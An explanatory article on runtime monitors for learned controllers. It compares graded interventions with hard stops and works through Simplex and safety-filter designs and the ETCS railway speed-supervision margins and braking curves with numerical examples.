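# Graded and hard-stop interventions in runtime monitors for learned controllers

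## What can a monitor do when a learned controller goes wrong?

A learned controller gets its behaviour from training rather than from an engineer's rules. Most are neural networks. They fly drones, steer cars and move robot arms, and some work purely in software. A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks the system's state or the controller's commands while the system runs. A supervisor is a monitor with the authority to change or replace those commands. Some supervisors can only make a hard stop, which removes all authority from the controller and halts the system. Others use graded intervention, which increases with the danger, in steps or continuously, before any full stop.

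Safety layers of this kind are older than machine learning. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, cite nuclear power plants' trip systems and railway signalling, which sets signals to stop when it detects a failure. Such layers often use basic, conventional technology and keep the system safe whatever the more complex controls do. They argue that a neural network can therefore run a dangerous process even though nobody has proved the network safe.

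Networks of useful size cannot be proved safe in advance, though such proof would be better. Winther and Fredriksen regard formal verification of large networks as impractical for now, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still describes complete verification of realistic systems as infeasible. Testing cannot replace proof, because it can reveal failures but cannot show that none remain. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, list what can go wrong in operation. The network may encounter objects unlike anything in its training data. An attacker may alter its input in ways too small for a person to see. The hardware that makes networks fast on average also has highly variable delays, so a correct steering command may arrive late, which can be as bad as sending a wrong one.

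Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, advise against adding a supervisor where a simple controller would do the job or where engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively, because a supervisor adds components that can fail and gives attackers more to target.

### The parts, and two ways to connect them

The usual arrangement has a main controller, a monitor, a backup controller, and a decision rule that determines which command reaches the motors or brakes and when the main controller takes over again. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this arrangement with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) of the F-16 fighter. The main controller is a human pilot, who, like a learned controller, cannot be verified. The monitor predicts the path that an automatic recovery would take and compares it with a terrain map. The backup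 controller can only roll the wings level and pull up. The decision rule starts that manoeuvre when the predicted path, with a buffer, touches the terrain, and ends it once the aircraft will clear the ground.

Auto GCAS is an example of the Simplex architecture, in which a supervisor switches from the main controller to a backup. Lui Sha described the architecture in a 2001 paper, and Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with a sorting program. A fast but unverified program sorts a list, a small verified routine checks the order, and a slow verified program sorts the list instead if the check fails or time runs out. The output is always correct, even if the fast program is faulty. Physical control is harder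 because often nobody can tell whether a single command is right. Sha therefore proposes checking only whether the state after the command would still lie within the region that the simple controller can stabilise, and allowing the command if it would. He cites the Boeing 777, whose elaborate normal flight controller should stay within the envelope of a second controller based on the older control laws of the 747.

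A safety filter leaves the main controller in place and corrects its commands. At every control cycle it looks for the command closest to the proposed one that still keeps the system safe, so a car drifting towards a kerb gets a small steering correction and otherwise drives on. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, also count switching to a fallback as a safety filter, but only the narrower sense, least-change correction, contrasts with Simplex. They say this correction gives smoother motion than a switch, which can flick back and forth when the main controller keeps pushing towards the boundary. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, report the same problem with filters, where small fluctuations near the boundary turn the constraint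 on and off and wear out the actuators. Neither design inherently avoids the problem. The section on limits that tighten continuously covers the mathematics of filters and of schemes that blend two controllers.

Both designs are meant to let engineers retrain or replace the learned part without repeating the safety argument. The 2026 draft *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* argues that no one in the field has precisely stated the condition under which this is possible, and that one widely used way of certifying such systems violates it.

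### The responses, from mildest to most severe

| Response | What happens | Who or what must act for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The monitor logs the event and the controller carries on | An engineer, who later reads the log and changes something; the current run has no protection |
| Warn | The monitor alerts a person | The person, who must notice, understand and respond in time |
| Restrict | The supervisor narrows the speeds or actions open to the controller | The controller, which must still be able to work within the limits |
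| Alter the command | A safety filter replaces the command with a nearby safe one | The filter, which needs a current estimate of the state and a safe command to choose |
| Switch to the backup | The backup controller issues the commands | The backup controller, starting from a state that it can still rescue |
| Stop | The system comes to a halt | The brakes or their equivalent, in a place where standing still is safe |
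| Latch | The intervention stays in force until a set condition holds | A sensor that detects the condition, or a person with the authority to reset |

Warnings are common in practice. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), 34 practitioners described how their systems handled violations and errors. The most common answer was notifying a human operator (30%), followed by handing control to the operator (20%) and autonomous action (16%). The sample is small, but the two most common answers both depend on a person. Hobbs and colleagues recount an F-16 flight in May 2016 that shows how relying on a person can fail. A student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Cockpit warnings sounded "altitude", then "pull up", and the instructor shouted over the radio three times, but the only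 person who could respond was unconscious. Auto GCAS then took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

A monitor can restrict a controller's options before it chooses an action or alter the action afterwards. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes both approaches for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. A pre-shield removes unsafe actions from the controller's options, while a post-shield replaces an unsafe action after the controller has chosen it. Either must usually decide immediately, because it cannot pause the environment while it calculates. A filter also needs a fallback for when its calculation finds no solution. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists this requirement alongside fresh state estimates and feasible corrections.

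A stop can protect a system without helping it complete its task. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) tested a stop on a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. After an alarm, the supervisor set the motion command to zero and locked the joints. Among 180 faulty runs, the share that became unsafe fell from 46.11% to 10.56%. The share that completed the task changed little, from 6.67% to 5.56%, because most of these runs would have failed anyway. For road vehicles, stopping is itself a task. When a vehicle cannot continue, a minimal risk manoeuvre brings it to a safer condition. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) treats this as a separate regime from responses that keep the journey going.

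The latch is last in the table because it makes the response it holds more severe, but it can be added to almost any of the others. Without a latch, the learned controller regains control as soon as the system is back within its safe region, and it may repeat the same error. Hobbs and colleagues describe Auto GCAS as a temporary latch, since the recovery continues until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Other latches last until a person resets the computer.

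### Strength, time and authority

A monitor's response can be graded in strength, time or authority. A response graded in strength uses more force as the danger rises, for example braking at 2 m/s² before braking at 5 m/s². When the response is graded in time, the monitor starts with a mild measure and waits to check whether it works. When it is graded in authority, the learned controller keeps full authority after a warning, loses part of it under a speed limit, and loses all of it when the backup takes over.

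Real schemes mix these. *Assured autonomy* (2025) proposes tightening the allowed actions when a hard threshold is breached, bringing in a conservative policy if the breach persists, and requiring a person's authorisation before the system commits to anything if a high-risk state is sustained. The controller therefore loses more authority the longer the problem lasts. But a physically mild response can also take away the controller's authority. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a design for robots under software agents, lets its supervisor continue, pause, stop, roll back to a safe state or escalate to a human. During a pause that preserves the robot's state, nothing the controller proposes takes effect.

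A supervisor can make small corrections and still be binary rather than graded. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), most existing safety filters follow a binary rule. They pass the command unchanged while the safety margin exceeds a threshold and correct it otherwise.

### Missed and nuisance interventions

A supervisor can fail in two ways. A missed intervention occurs when the system becomes unsafe and the supervisor did nothing or acted too late to matter. A nuisance intervention occurs when the supervisor intervenes in a situation that would have stayed safe anyway. Late action counts as a miss because, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes, detecting an anomaly is useless once no safe response remains. The paper asks designers to give every monitored condition a required response, a deadline and a responsible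 authority.

Loosening a monitor's threshold usually catches more failures but raises more false alarms. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) replayed recorded runs of software agents through a monitor that looked for signs of failure, such as loops. At a strict threshold, the monitor raised no false alarms and caught 11.3% of the failures. At a looser one, it caught 85.2%, and about one alarm in seven was false. The paper recommends the strict threshold for resetting an agent automatically and the looser one for alerting a person, so the tolerable error rate depends on what the alarm triggers.

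For lift doors, a nuisance intervention is better than a missed one, because a door that reopens for nobody only delays passengers by a few seconds. But Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot had said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, and it could then prevent no collisions at all.

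Even a correct alarm may not be worth acting on. *RESCUE* (2026) compared two responses to the same alarms on vision-language-action robots and found that a scripted recovery cut the excess cost by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4 relative to an immediate stop and reset. Yet in the two main tests with strong controllers, no monitor showed a lower cost than never intervening, with either response. These results cover particular monitors and robots, but they make never intervening a serious baseline that any supervisor has to beat.

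### The recoverable set

How long a supervisor can wait before intervening depends on what its backup controller can do. The recoverable set contains the states from which the backup controller can still keep the system safe. It is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time.

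Suppose a vehicle approaches an obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and its supervisor can brake at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 s. The vehicle travels 20 × 0.5 = 10 m during the delay. Braking from speed *v* at deceleration *a* takes *v*²/(2*a*), here 400/10 = 40 m. The vehicle therefore needs 50 m to stop, so at this speed the recoverable set contains every position at least 50 m from the obstacle, and the supervisor must act before the vehicle gets any closer.

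If the supervisor brakes gently instead, at 2 m/s², the vehicle still travels 10 m during the delay, but braking takes 400/4 = 100 m, and the total rises to 110 m. The supervisor could also brake gently for two seconds after the delay and then brake hard. The gentle braking covers 36 m and lowers the speed to 16 m/s, and the hard braking takes another 25.6 m. Including the delay, the total is about 72 m, provided that switching to hard braking adds no further delay.

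The set therefore depends on the backup as well as the vehicle, and engineers must estimate it. Jäger and colleagues explain that an estimate that is too large is unsafe, because the supervisor relies on a backup that will fail, while one that is too small makes the supervisor switch too early and sacrifices performance that the learned controller was installed to provide. The backup must also bring the vehicle to a state where it can remain safe. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) gives the simple example of an aircraft at zero altitude and zero speed, which stays safe by doing nothing. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its backup may have to lead to a safe circling pattern instead.

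In the braking example, the gentle response must begin 60 m before the hard one, which is three seconds earlier at 20 m/s. A controller that is working correctly might have slowed down by itself in those three seconds, making the intervention unnecessary. Starting early is worthwhile only if the gentler braking avoids enough harm to passengers, following traffic or the task to outweigh the extra interventions.

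## How does railway speed supervision move from a warning to the emergency brake?

The European Train Control System (ETCS), the EU's common system for signalling and speed supervision, settles this trade-off between early and late intervention in a public specification. Its on-board computer compares the train's speed and position with the limits on the track ahead, prompts the driver to slow down, and applies the brakes if the driver does not. The main controller is usually a person, as in Auto GCAS, but the supervisor does the same job as one that monitors a neural network.

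ETCS commands the brakes but does not supply the braking force. ERA's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020), a guide from the EU's rail agency, separates these responsibilities. The safety target for the on-board equipment, 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, covers only failures to command the brakes when required. The section on tolerance margins discusses whether the brakes then slow the train as predicted.

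An earlier version of the specification set out the principles of braking supervision but no common calculation method, so computers from different suppliers produced different braking distances for the same type of train. According to ERA, the railways and suppliers took more than ten years to agree on a stable method.

ETCS supervises train speed with three monitors, only one of which is active at a time (Braunstein, Haxthausen and colleagues, 2014, *Complete Model-Based Equivalence Class Testing for the ETCS Ceiling Speed Monitor*). Ceiling speed monitoring enforces the highest speed allowed on the current stretch of track. Target speed monitoring takes over when the train has to brake towards a lower limit or a stopping point. Release speed monitoring covers the final approach to a stopping point, where the train may continue at a reduced speed.

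### Ceiling speed monitoring

The ceiling speed monitor compares the train's estimated speed, *v*, with the current limit, *V*. If several restrictions apply at once, *V* is the strictest. The monitor has five states, and the three margins *d* in the table depend on *V*.

| State | Condition for entering it | What happens | Condition for returning to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | *v* ≤ *V* | The driver sees the permitted speed and the brakes stay off | (already normal) |
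| Overspeed | *v* > *V* | The display changes and also shows the speed at which ETCS will brake | *v* ≤ *V* |
| Warning | *v* > *V* + *d*(warning) | A continuous sound joins the changed display | *v* ≤ *V* |
| Service brake | *v* > *V* + *d*(service) | ETCS commands the service brake, or the emergency brake if it cannot use the service brake | *v* ≤ *V* |
| Emergency brake | *v* > *V* + *d*(emergency) | ETCS commands the emergency brake | Standstill, or *v* ≤ *V* where national rules allow it |

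ERA's *ETCS control elements (CNT)*, a chapter of its handbook for drivers, describes what the driver sees and hears. The speed pointer is grey in normal running, orange above the permitted speed and red once ETCS intervenes. A continuous sound plays while the speed exceeds the warning threshold.

Up to this point the driver keeps full control of the train, and only the information on the display has changed. The driver can see how many km/h remain before ETCS brakes and can avoid the intervention by slowing down.

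The next step is a service brake command, which applies at full effort the brake that drivers use for ordinary slowing and stopping, according to ERA's glossary entry *Service brake command, ETCS*. The two strengths of ETCS brake command, service and emergency, therefore both brake the train hard. In their model of the monitor, Braunstein and colleagues also assume that the train cuts its traction power whenever ETCS commands a brake, if the train has the necessary connection.

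### The three margins

All three margins follow one pattern, which Braunstein, Peleska and colleagues (2014), in *A SysML Test Model and Test Suite for the ETCS Ceiling Speed*, set out with its constants. Each margin has a minimum value for limits up to 110 km/h. Above that it grows in a straight line until it reaches a maximum:

*d*(*V*) = *d*min for *V* ≤ *V*min

*d*(*V*) = min{*d*min + *C* × (*V* − *V*min), *d*max} for *V* > *V*min

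where *C* = (*d*max − *d*min) / (*V*max − *V*min)

| Margin | *d*min (km/h) | *d*max (km/h) | *V*min (km/h) | *V*max (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 4 | 5 | 110 | 140 |
| Service brake | 5.5 | 10 | 110 | 210 |
| Emergency brake | 7.5 | 15 | 110 | 210 |

For the warning, the slope *C* is (5 − 4)/(140 − 110) = 1/30. The margin above 110 km/h is therefore 4 + (*V* − 110)/30, which simplifies to 1/3 + *V*/30. The same steps for the two brakes give the complete set for limits above 110 km/h:

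*d*(warning) = min{1/3 + *V*/30, 5}

*d*(service) = min{0.55 + 0.045*V*, 10}

*d*(emergency) = min{−0.75 + 0.075*V*, 15}

At a limit of 160 km/h, the warning formula gives a margin of 5.67 km/h, which is capped at 5 km/h, so the warning starts above 165 km/h. The service brake margin is 0.55 + 7.2 = 7.75 km/h, and the emergency brake margin is −0.75 + 12 = 11.25 km/h. At a limit of 300 km/h, all three margins are at their caps.

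| Limit (km/h) | Warning above | Service brake above | Emergency brake above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 104 | 105.5 | 107.5 |
| 160 | 165 | 167.75 | 171.25 |
| 300 | 305 | 310 | 315 |

The constants come from the edition of Subset-026, the ETCS system requirements specification, that Braunstein and colleagues used in 2014. There are later editions, including version 4.0.0, which ERA (2024) uses for its braking curve calculator. The thresholds above therefore describe the 2014 model, and an engineer working on a particular train would need to check them against the edition that applies to it.

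The margins grow with the limit, but not in proportion to it. The emergency brake margin is 7.5 km/h at a limit of 40 km/h, almost 19% of the limit, and 15 km/h at 300 km/h, only 5%. The gap between the warning and the service brake also widens, from 1.5 km/h at a limit of 100 km/h to 5 km/h at 300 km/h.

Because these margins are set in km/h, the time they give the driver to react depends on how fast the train is accelerating. A train accelerating at 0.1 m/s², roughly what gravity alone would cause on a 1% downhill slope, gains 0.36 km/h every second. At a limit of 100 km/h, the warning sounds about 11 seconds after the train passes the limit, and the service brake follows about 4 seconds later. At a limit of 300 km/h, both intervals are about 14 seconds. But if the train accelerates at 0.5 m/s² past a limit of 100 km/h, the service brake follows the warning in less than a second, too quickly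 for most drivers to respond.

### When the measured speed jumps

A train's measured speed can jump by 15 km/h in an instant, even though the train itself cannot accelerate that fast. Braunstein and colleagues give the example of a speed sensor that temporarily supplies no data. When the data return, the monitor receives a value far above the previous one.

Suppose the limit is 160 km/h and the speed reading jumps from 158 to 175, which is above all three thresholds. In the model, the monitor moves from normal to overspeed, then through warning and service brake to emergency brake, because the condition for each state already holds. It makes all these moves before it accepts another speed reading, so the train's brakes receive only the final command. The specification requires this direct jump from normal running to intervention.

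The grading therefore adds no delay when the danger is already severe, because the monitor can brake without first sounding a warning for a few seconds. This is the main difference between the ceiling speed monitor and a response that escalates over time.

The same rule makes the train vulnerable to bad measurements. If the reading of 175 km/h is false and the train was travelling safely at 158, the emergency brake still comes on. The milder states do not prevent this because the monitor passes through them without spending any time there. The rule accepts unnecessary interventions to avoid missing necessary ones, which is reasonable if the monitor cannot distinguish real readings from false ones. To reduce false interventions, designers have to improve the speed measurement before it reaches the monitor.

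If the train is already above the limit when ceiling speed monitoring starts, the specification requires the monitor to move immediately to the state that matches the train's speed.

These rules are simple enough for engineers to test much more thoroughly than a neural network. Speed can take infinitely many values, but the monitor has only a few internal states and outputs. Braunstein and colleagues divide the possible inputs into classes that the monitor should treat alike, then test sequences of representative values. Every correct implementation passes this finite set of tests, and every incorrect one fails if its faults fall within a defined range. The tests may miss faults outside that range, so the guarantee depends on the engineers' assumptions about what can go wrong.

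### How the brakes release

Once ETCS has commanded a brake, it must keep applying it until a set condition holds. For the service brake, the speed must fall to the limit or below, not just below the higher threshold that triggered the brake. At a limit of 160 km/h, the service brake comes on above 167.75 km/h and stays on until the train slows to 160 km/h.

This gap of 7.75 km/h prevents the brake from switching on and off around a single threshold, as happens in some safety filters. The warning state works the same way. A train that slows from 166 km/h to 162 stays in the warning state, while a train that has just accelerated to 162 would be in the overspeed state. The monitor can enter any state directly when the speed rises, but when the speed falls it can only return to normal.

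A change in the limit can also end an intervention. Suppose the service brake is slowing a train from 106 km/h under a temporary limit of 100 km/h. If the restriction ends and the limit rises to 160 km/h, the train is below the limit and the brake releases.

The emergency brake may be harder to release. Each country sets a value that determines whether the brake can release once the train is back at the permitted speed or must stay on until the train stops. Braunstein and colleagues note that this value may change when a train crosses a border. The same error at the same speed could therefore delay a train by a few seconds in one country and stop it in another.

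Holding the emergency brake until the train stops can be justified. On a train with a working service brake connection, ETCS has already commanded full service braking before the speed reaches the emergency threshold, unless the speed reading has jumped. If the train still reaches the threshold, the service brake failed to hold it or took too long to build up force. Something other than the driver's inattention may be wrong, and stopping gives the crew a chance to find out. After a false speed reading, however, holding the brake stops a healthy train, possibly in a bad place.

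The specification has a special rule for trains on which ETCS cannot use the service brake. When such a train passes the service brake threshold, ETCS commands the emergency brake instead, but releases it under the service brake rule. In a country that requires a standstill after emergency braking, whether the brake holds until the train stops therefore depends on how far the train exceeded the limit, not on which brake ETCS used. For example, if the limit is 160 km/h and the train reaches 169 km/h, the emergency brake comes on and releases at 160 km/h. If the train reaches 172 km/h, it has also passed the emergency threshold, and the brake holds until the train stops.

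### Braking towards a stopping point

As a train approaches a place where it must stop, the safe speed falls with every metre. A fixed margin in km/h therefore does not work, and the monitor has to calculate where braking must begin.

In ERA's description, the computer works backwards from the target, using the deceleration that the emergency brake can guarantee and the slope of the track. This produces a curve of speed against distance, which is flatter for a train with weaker brakes. Several times a second, the computer calculates how much distance the train would need if ETCS commanded the emergency brake at that moment. It assumes that the train keeps accelerating at the measured rate while the brake builds up force, and that the true speed exceeds the measured speed by the possible measurement error.

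The result is the emergency brake intervention limit, the last point at which ETCS can leave the driver in charge. It is the computer's estimate of the edge of the recoverable set, with the emergency brake as the backup controller.

The computer must also allow for uncertainty about where the train is. In ERA's calculator, the standard position error is 5 m plus 5% of the distance travelled since the train last passed a balise, a transponder on the track that gives it a known position. After 1 km, the error is 55 m, and the emergency brake limit stays that much closer to the train until the next balise corrects the position.

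The other limits lie before the emergency brake limit, in this order:

| Limit | What happens when the train passes it | What it gives time for |
|---|---|---|
| Indication | The display turns yellow and a sound plays | The driver can apply the service brake before the permitted speed starts to fall |
| Permitted speed | The display turns orange and a sound plays | The driver can still brake in time to avoid an ETCS intervention |
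| Warning | A further sound plays continuously | The driver has a last audible prompt before ETCS brakes |
| Service brake intervention (optional) | ETCS commands full service braking | The service brake can build up force before the train reaches the emergency brake limit |
| Emergency brake intervention | ETCS commands the emergency brake | The emergency brake can stop the train before the place that ETCS protects |

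Each of these limits is a location that depends on the train's current speed. As the train slows down, the limits move closer to the target, so a driver who brakes early enough may never pass the permitted speed limit. According to the driver's handbook, the display stays grey if the train approaches the target at well below the permitted speed, which spares the driver an unnecessary prompt. Some countries also switch on a countdown to the indication, which the display shows as a growing white square.

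In ERA's examples, the driver of a passenger train has 9 seconds between the indication and the permitted speed limit. At 160 km/h, the train covers 400 m in that time. If the train has no service brake step, the driver then has another 4 seconds, or 178 m, before the emergency brake limit. Freight trains have more time after the indication because their brakes respond more slowly. ERA multiplies the service brake's build-up time by 0.8 and adds 4 seconds, which gives 15.3 seconds for one freight train and 19.7 seconds for another with slower brakes.

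Here the designers set the time the driver has to respond, in seconds, and the computer converts it into distance. A train at 300 km/h gets the same 9 seconds as one at 160 km/h, but covers 750 m in that time instead of 400 m. This corrects the weakness of the ceiling speed margins, which leave less time between warning and braking if the train accelerates hard. The design still assumes that the driver notices the indication and responds. The section on warnings covers what happens when drivers grow used to alarms.

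When the train nears the end of the track it has permission to use, ETCS may display a release speed, for example 30 km/h. The train may continue at or below that speed, and ETCS commands the service brake if the train exceeds it.

### Why the service brake step is optional

ETCS could protect the stopping point with the emergency brake alone. According to ERA, the service brake step exists because frequent emergency braking can damage the train and the track. The service brake therefore mainly makes interventions less damaging, while the emergency brake limit protects the stopping point.

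Adding a service braking step requires extra distance because the service brake needs time to build up force, just as gentle braking did in the earlier example of a vehicle and an obstacle. A railway that runs trains close together may be reluctant to give up that distance, but one whose drivers often pass the intervention point may prefer to do so to protect its wheels and rails from emergency braking.

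ETCS can command the service brake only if the train has the equipment for it. During target speed monitoring, the country must also permit its use, and ERA's calculator includes this permission among the national values that a user can change. If the equipment or the required permission is missing, ETCS commands the emergency brake wherever it would have commanded the service brake. The same train approaching a stopping point can therefore have a graded brake response in one country and a single hard response in another. During ceiling speed monitoring, only the train's equipment matters.

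### Why a red signal is too late

Some older train protection systems give a warning and then stop the train if it passes a red signal. ERA compares ETCS to a parachute and says a system that reacts only at the red signal is at most a parachute that opens too close to the ground.

A train at 160 km/h that brakes at a steady 1 m/s² needs 44.4²/2, or about 990 m, to stop, even if the brakes act immediately. If the supervisor first intervenes at the signal, the train stops almost a kilometre beyond it. The late stop may still prevent a collision or make one less severe, but it cannot keep the train within its permitted section. ERA gives no accident statistics here, but the argument rests on braking distance.

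In traditional lineside signalling, a warning signal stands at a fixed distance ahead of the stop signal, and the driver must begin braking there. A train with weak brakes has to run more slowly so that it can stop within that distance. Under ETCS, the same train can run at the normal line speed because the computer sets an earlier braking point. This works only if the driver follows the display in the cab, since no lineside signal could stand in the right place for every train.

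Starting the indication early reduces line capacity. The distance from the indication to the stopping point largely determines how closely one train can follow another without slowing down, and each second allowed for the driver and each metre allowed for uncertainty adds to that distance. This is the railway's version of the nuisance intervention problem, because margins that protect against rare failures also affect trains whose drivers and brakes are working normally.

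### When software drives the train

In automatic train operation (ATO), software controls the traction and brakes instead of the driver. The version that runs with ETCS follows a speed profile designed to keep the train on its timetable. It can also stop the train accurately at a platform and open and close the doors. ERA's handbook calls these non-safety functions. ETCS still enforces the speed and distance limits, and the ATO equipment does not command the emergency brake.

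This is a Simplex architecture, with the ATO equipment as the main controller and braking to a stop as the backup. Calculating the emergency brake limit requires the train's position, speed, acceleration and braking data, as well as data on the track ahead, but no information about how the driver or the software chooses commands. The same brake limits would therefore apply whether a software fault or a driver's mistake made the train run too fast.

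The arrangement is already part of EU signalling law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/693* (2026) provides for new procedures to test ATO equipment and the latest generation of ETCS equipment. The ATO in the handbook follows a calculated speed profile and, as described, does not require a learned controller. The section on choosing between slowing, switching and stopping describes an experiment with a learned train controller.

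Warnings are less useful when automatic train operation (ATO) software replaces the driver. An orange pointer and a continuous sound can make a person brake, but they have no effect on software unless it receives the same information as data. ATO software that works properly should keep the train below the permitted speed and never need a warning. If the software fails and the train accelerates, the warning can help only if the person in the cab notices and takes over in time. Otherwise, the first effective response is the service brake, or the emergency brake on a train without the service brake step.

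The protection is also limited to what ETCS measures. ETCS can stop a train that is going too fast or too far, but checking speed and distance does not show whether the doors are opening on the right side. The handbook assigns the remaining safety functions to other systems, so a railway that hands more tasks to software needs a separate safeguard for each hazard that these checks miss.

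## How large must the tolerance margins be?

Every ETCS limit is set short of the danger it guards against. Supervisors in other fields need similar margins because the monitor's measurements may be wrong, and because an intervention takes time to work, during which the situation may get worse. The intervention may also work less well than its designers expected.

The vehicle in the first section needed 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 s and brakes that delivered 5 m/s². That calculation left no room for error. Suppose that the speedometer may read 0.6 m/s too low and the position may be 1 m out. The controller may accelerate at 1 m/s² during the delay, and worn brakes may deliver only 80% of their nominal force. The distance then becomes

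*D* = *e* + (*v* + *s*)*t* + ½*rt*² + (*v* + *s* + *rt*)² / (2*ka*)

where *e* is the position error, *s* the speed error, *t* the delay, *r* the worst acceleration during the delay, *a* the nominal deceleration and *k* the fraction of it that the brakes deliver.

| Errors allowed for | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0 m |
| Weak brakes | 60.0 m |
| Weak brakes and speed error | 63.3 m |
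| Weak brakes, speed error and acceleration | 66.1 m |
| All of these and position error | 67.1 m |

The margin is 17 m, of which 10 m allows for weak brakes. Knowing more about the brakes would therefore shorten the margin more than a perfect speedometer would. The margin also assumes that every error is at its worst at the same moment. This will rarely happen, but a guarantee that does not depend on probabilities has to allow for it.

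### The gap between two steps

A supervisor with two steps needs a second kind of margin. The severe step must start early enough to keep the system safe, and the milder step must start far enough ahead of it to have a chance of making it unnecessary.

Suppose that the danger is rising at no more than *r* per second, and that the milder step needs *t* seconds to stop the rise. In that time the danger can grow by *r* × *t*. If the gap between the two thresholds is smaller than this, the severe step can begin before the milder one has worked. Hence

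gap ≥ fastest worsening rate × delay of the milder step

The delay lasts until the milder step stops the worsening, not just until it starts to act. If the milder step is too weak to stop the worsening, no gap is large enough.

At a limit of 160 km/h, the ETCS thresholds for the service brake and the emergency brake are 3.5 km/h apart. Suppose the service brake takes 3 s to stop the train from gaining speed. A train accelerating at 0.2 m/s², roughly the effect of a 2% downhill slope, gains 0.6 m/s (2.2 km/h) in that time and stays below the emergency threshold. A train accelerating at 0.5 m/s² would gain 5.4 km/h, so it reaches the emergency threshold before the service brake can stop it from gaining speed.

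| Speed limit | Gap between the brake thresholds | Fastest acceleration that fits, with a 3 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km/h | 2.0 km/h | 0.19 m/s² |
| 160 km/h | 3.5 km/h | 0.32 m/s² |
| 300 km/h | 5.0 km/h | 0.46 m/s² |

The train on the 2% slope narrowly fails the test at 100 km/h. Cutting traction as soon as ETCS commands a brake helps, because the motors then stop adding to the worsening rate.

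If the gap between the service-brake and emergency-brake thresholds is too small, the train is still safe as long as the emergency threshold is set correctly, but it undergoes the emergency braking that the service brake was meant to prevent. Designers can widen the gap by lowering the service-brake threshold, which causes more nuisance interventions, or by raising the emergency threshold, which uses up safety margin. Making the service brake act faster avoids both problems.

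The same rule applies to margins measured in distance. As a train approaches a stopping point, the remaining distance shrinks at the train's speed, so the margin must be at least speed times delay. At 160 km/h, a service brake with a 3 s delay must be triggered at least 133 m before the emergency brake limit.

### How much braking can the supervisor count on?

Weak brakes dominated the margin in the example above, and ETCS handles them with explicit discounts. The calculation starts from the nominal emergency deceleration, measured under set reference conditions with all the brakes working. ERA gives the formula for trains with a fixed composition, whose brake data engineers can load in advance:

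*A*(safe) = *A*(nominal) × *K*(dry) × [*K*(wet) + *w* × (1 − *K*(wet))]

*K*(dry) accounts for variation in deceleration on dry rails. Brake pads and cylinders vary and components fail, so two emergency stops by the same train do not give the same deceleration. Engineers can simulate a very large number of stops with randomly drawn values (the Monte Carlo method) to find the deceleration that the train will achieve with a chosen probability. In ERA's example of a high-speed train, the confidence level is 99.9999999%, so the chance that a single emergency stop on dry rails falls below the discounted deceleration is one in a billion. At that level *K*(dry) is about 0.8, varying a little with speed.

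*K*(wet) accounts for the loss of grip on wet rails and is 0.893 in ERA's example. A railway whose rails have better grip than the reference condition can reduce this discount by raising the weight *w* from 0 (full discount) towards 1 (no discount). The example uses *w* = 0, so a nominal deceleration of 1 m/s² counts as 1 × 0.8 × 0.893 = 0.71 m/s². On level track this makes the braking part of the stopping distance 40% longer. The example also has a 1% downhill slope, which reduces the deceleration by roughly another 0.1 m/s².

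The one-in-a-billion figure applies to one brake application on dry rails, while the 10⁻⁹ target for the on-board equipment applies to an hour of operation. ERA describes braking on wet rails as extremely difficult to model, so *K*(wet) comes from field tests at one reference level of reduced grip and has no probability attached. The margin could be too small on rails more slippery than the reference, however high the confidence level is.

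The train operator supplies the formula's two *K* factors, and the infrastructure manager chooses the confidence level and *w*. The European standard EN 17997:2025 covers the method for deriving the factors and gives guidance on the Monte Carlo step, according to iTeh Standards' *Railway applications* (2025).

A train's total braking force is more predictable when it has more brakes, because one weak unit matters less. Longer trains therefore get more favourable dry-rail factors, according to *Modellierung von Guidance Curves für den Digitalen Knoten Stuttgart* (Vogel, 2026), which draws on work on the brake settings of 522 trainsets in south-west Germany.

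Freight trains change composition too often to use train-specific brake data. Their crews enter a single figure for braking power, and the computer converts it into a deceleration using a general model and correction factors from the infrastructure manager. ERA compares the two methods for a three-coach passenger train at 160 km/h. The train needs 2,107 m from the first indication to the stopping point with its own brake data, and 2,464 m with the general model. The extra 357 m comes from having less information about the same brakes. ERA adds that nobody has quantified the reliability of the braking curve produced by the general model.

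### What the graded steps cost

In ERA's examples, a large part of the total distance is only there to give the driver time to respond. None of the trains in these examples has a service brake step.

| Train | Speed | Time for the driver | Distance covered in that time | Total distance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed passenger | 300 km/h | 13 s | 1,083 m | 7,513 m | 14% |
| Conventional passenger | 160 km/h | 13 s | 578 m | 2,107 m | 27% |
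| Freight, faster brakes | 160 km/h | 19.3 s | 858 m | 2,961 m | 29% |
| Freight, slower brakes | 100 km/h | 23.7 s | 658 m | 2,189 m | 30% |

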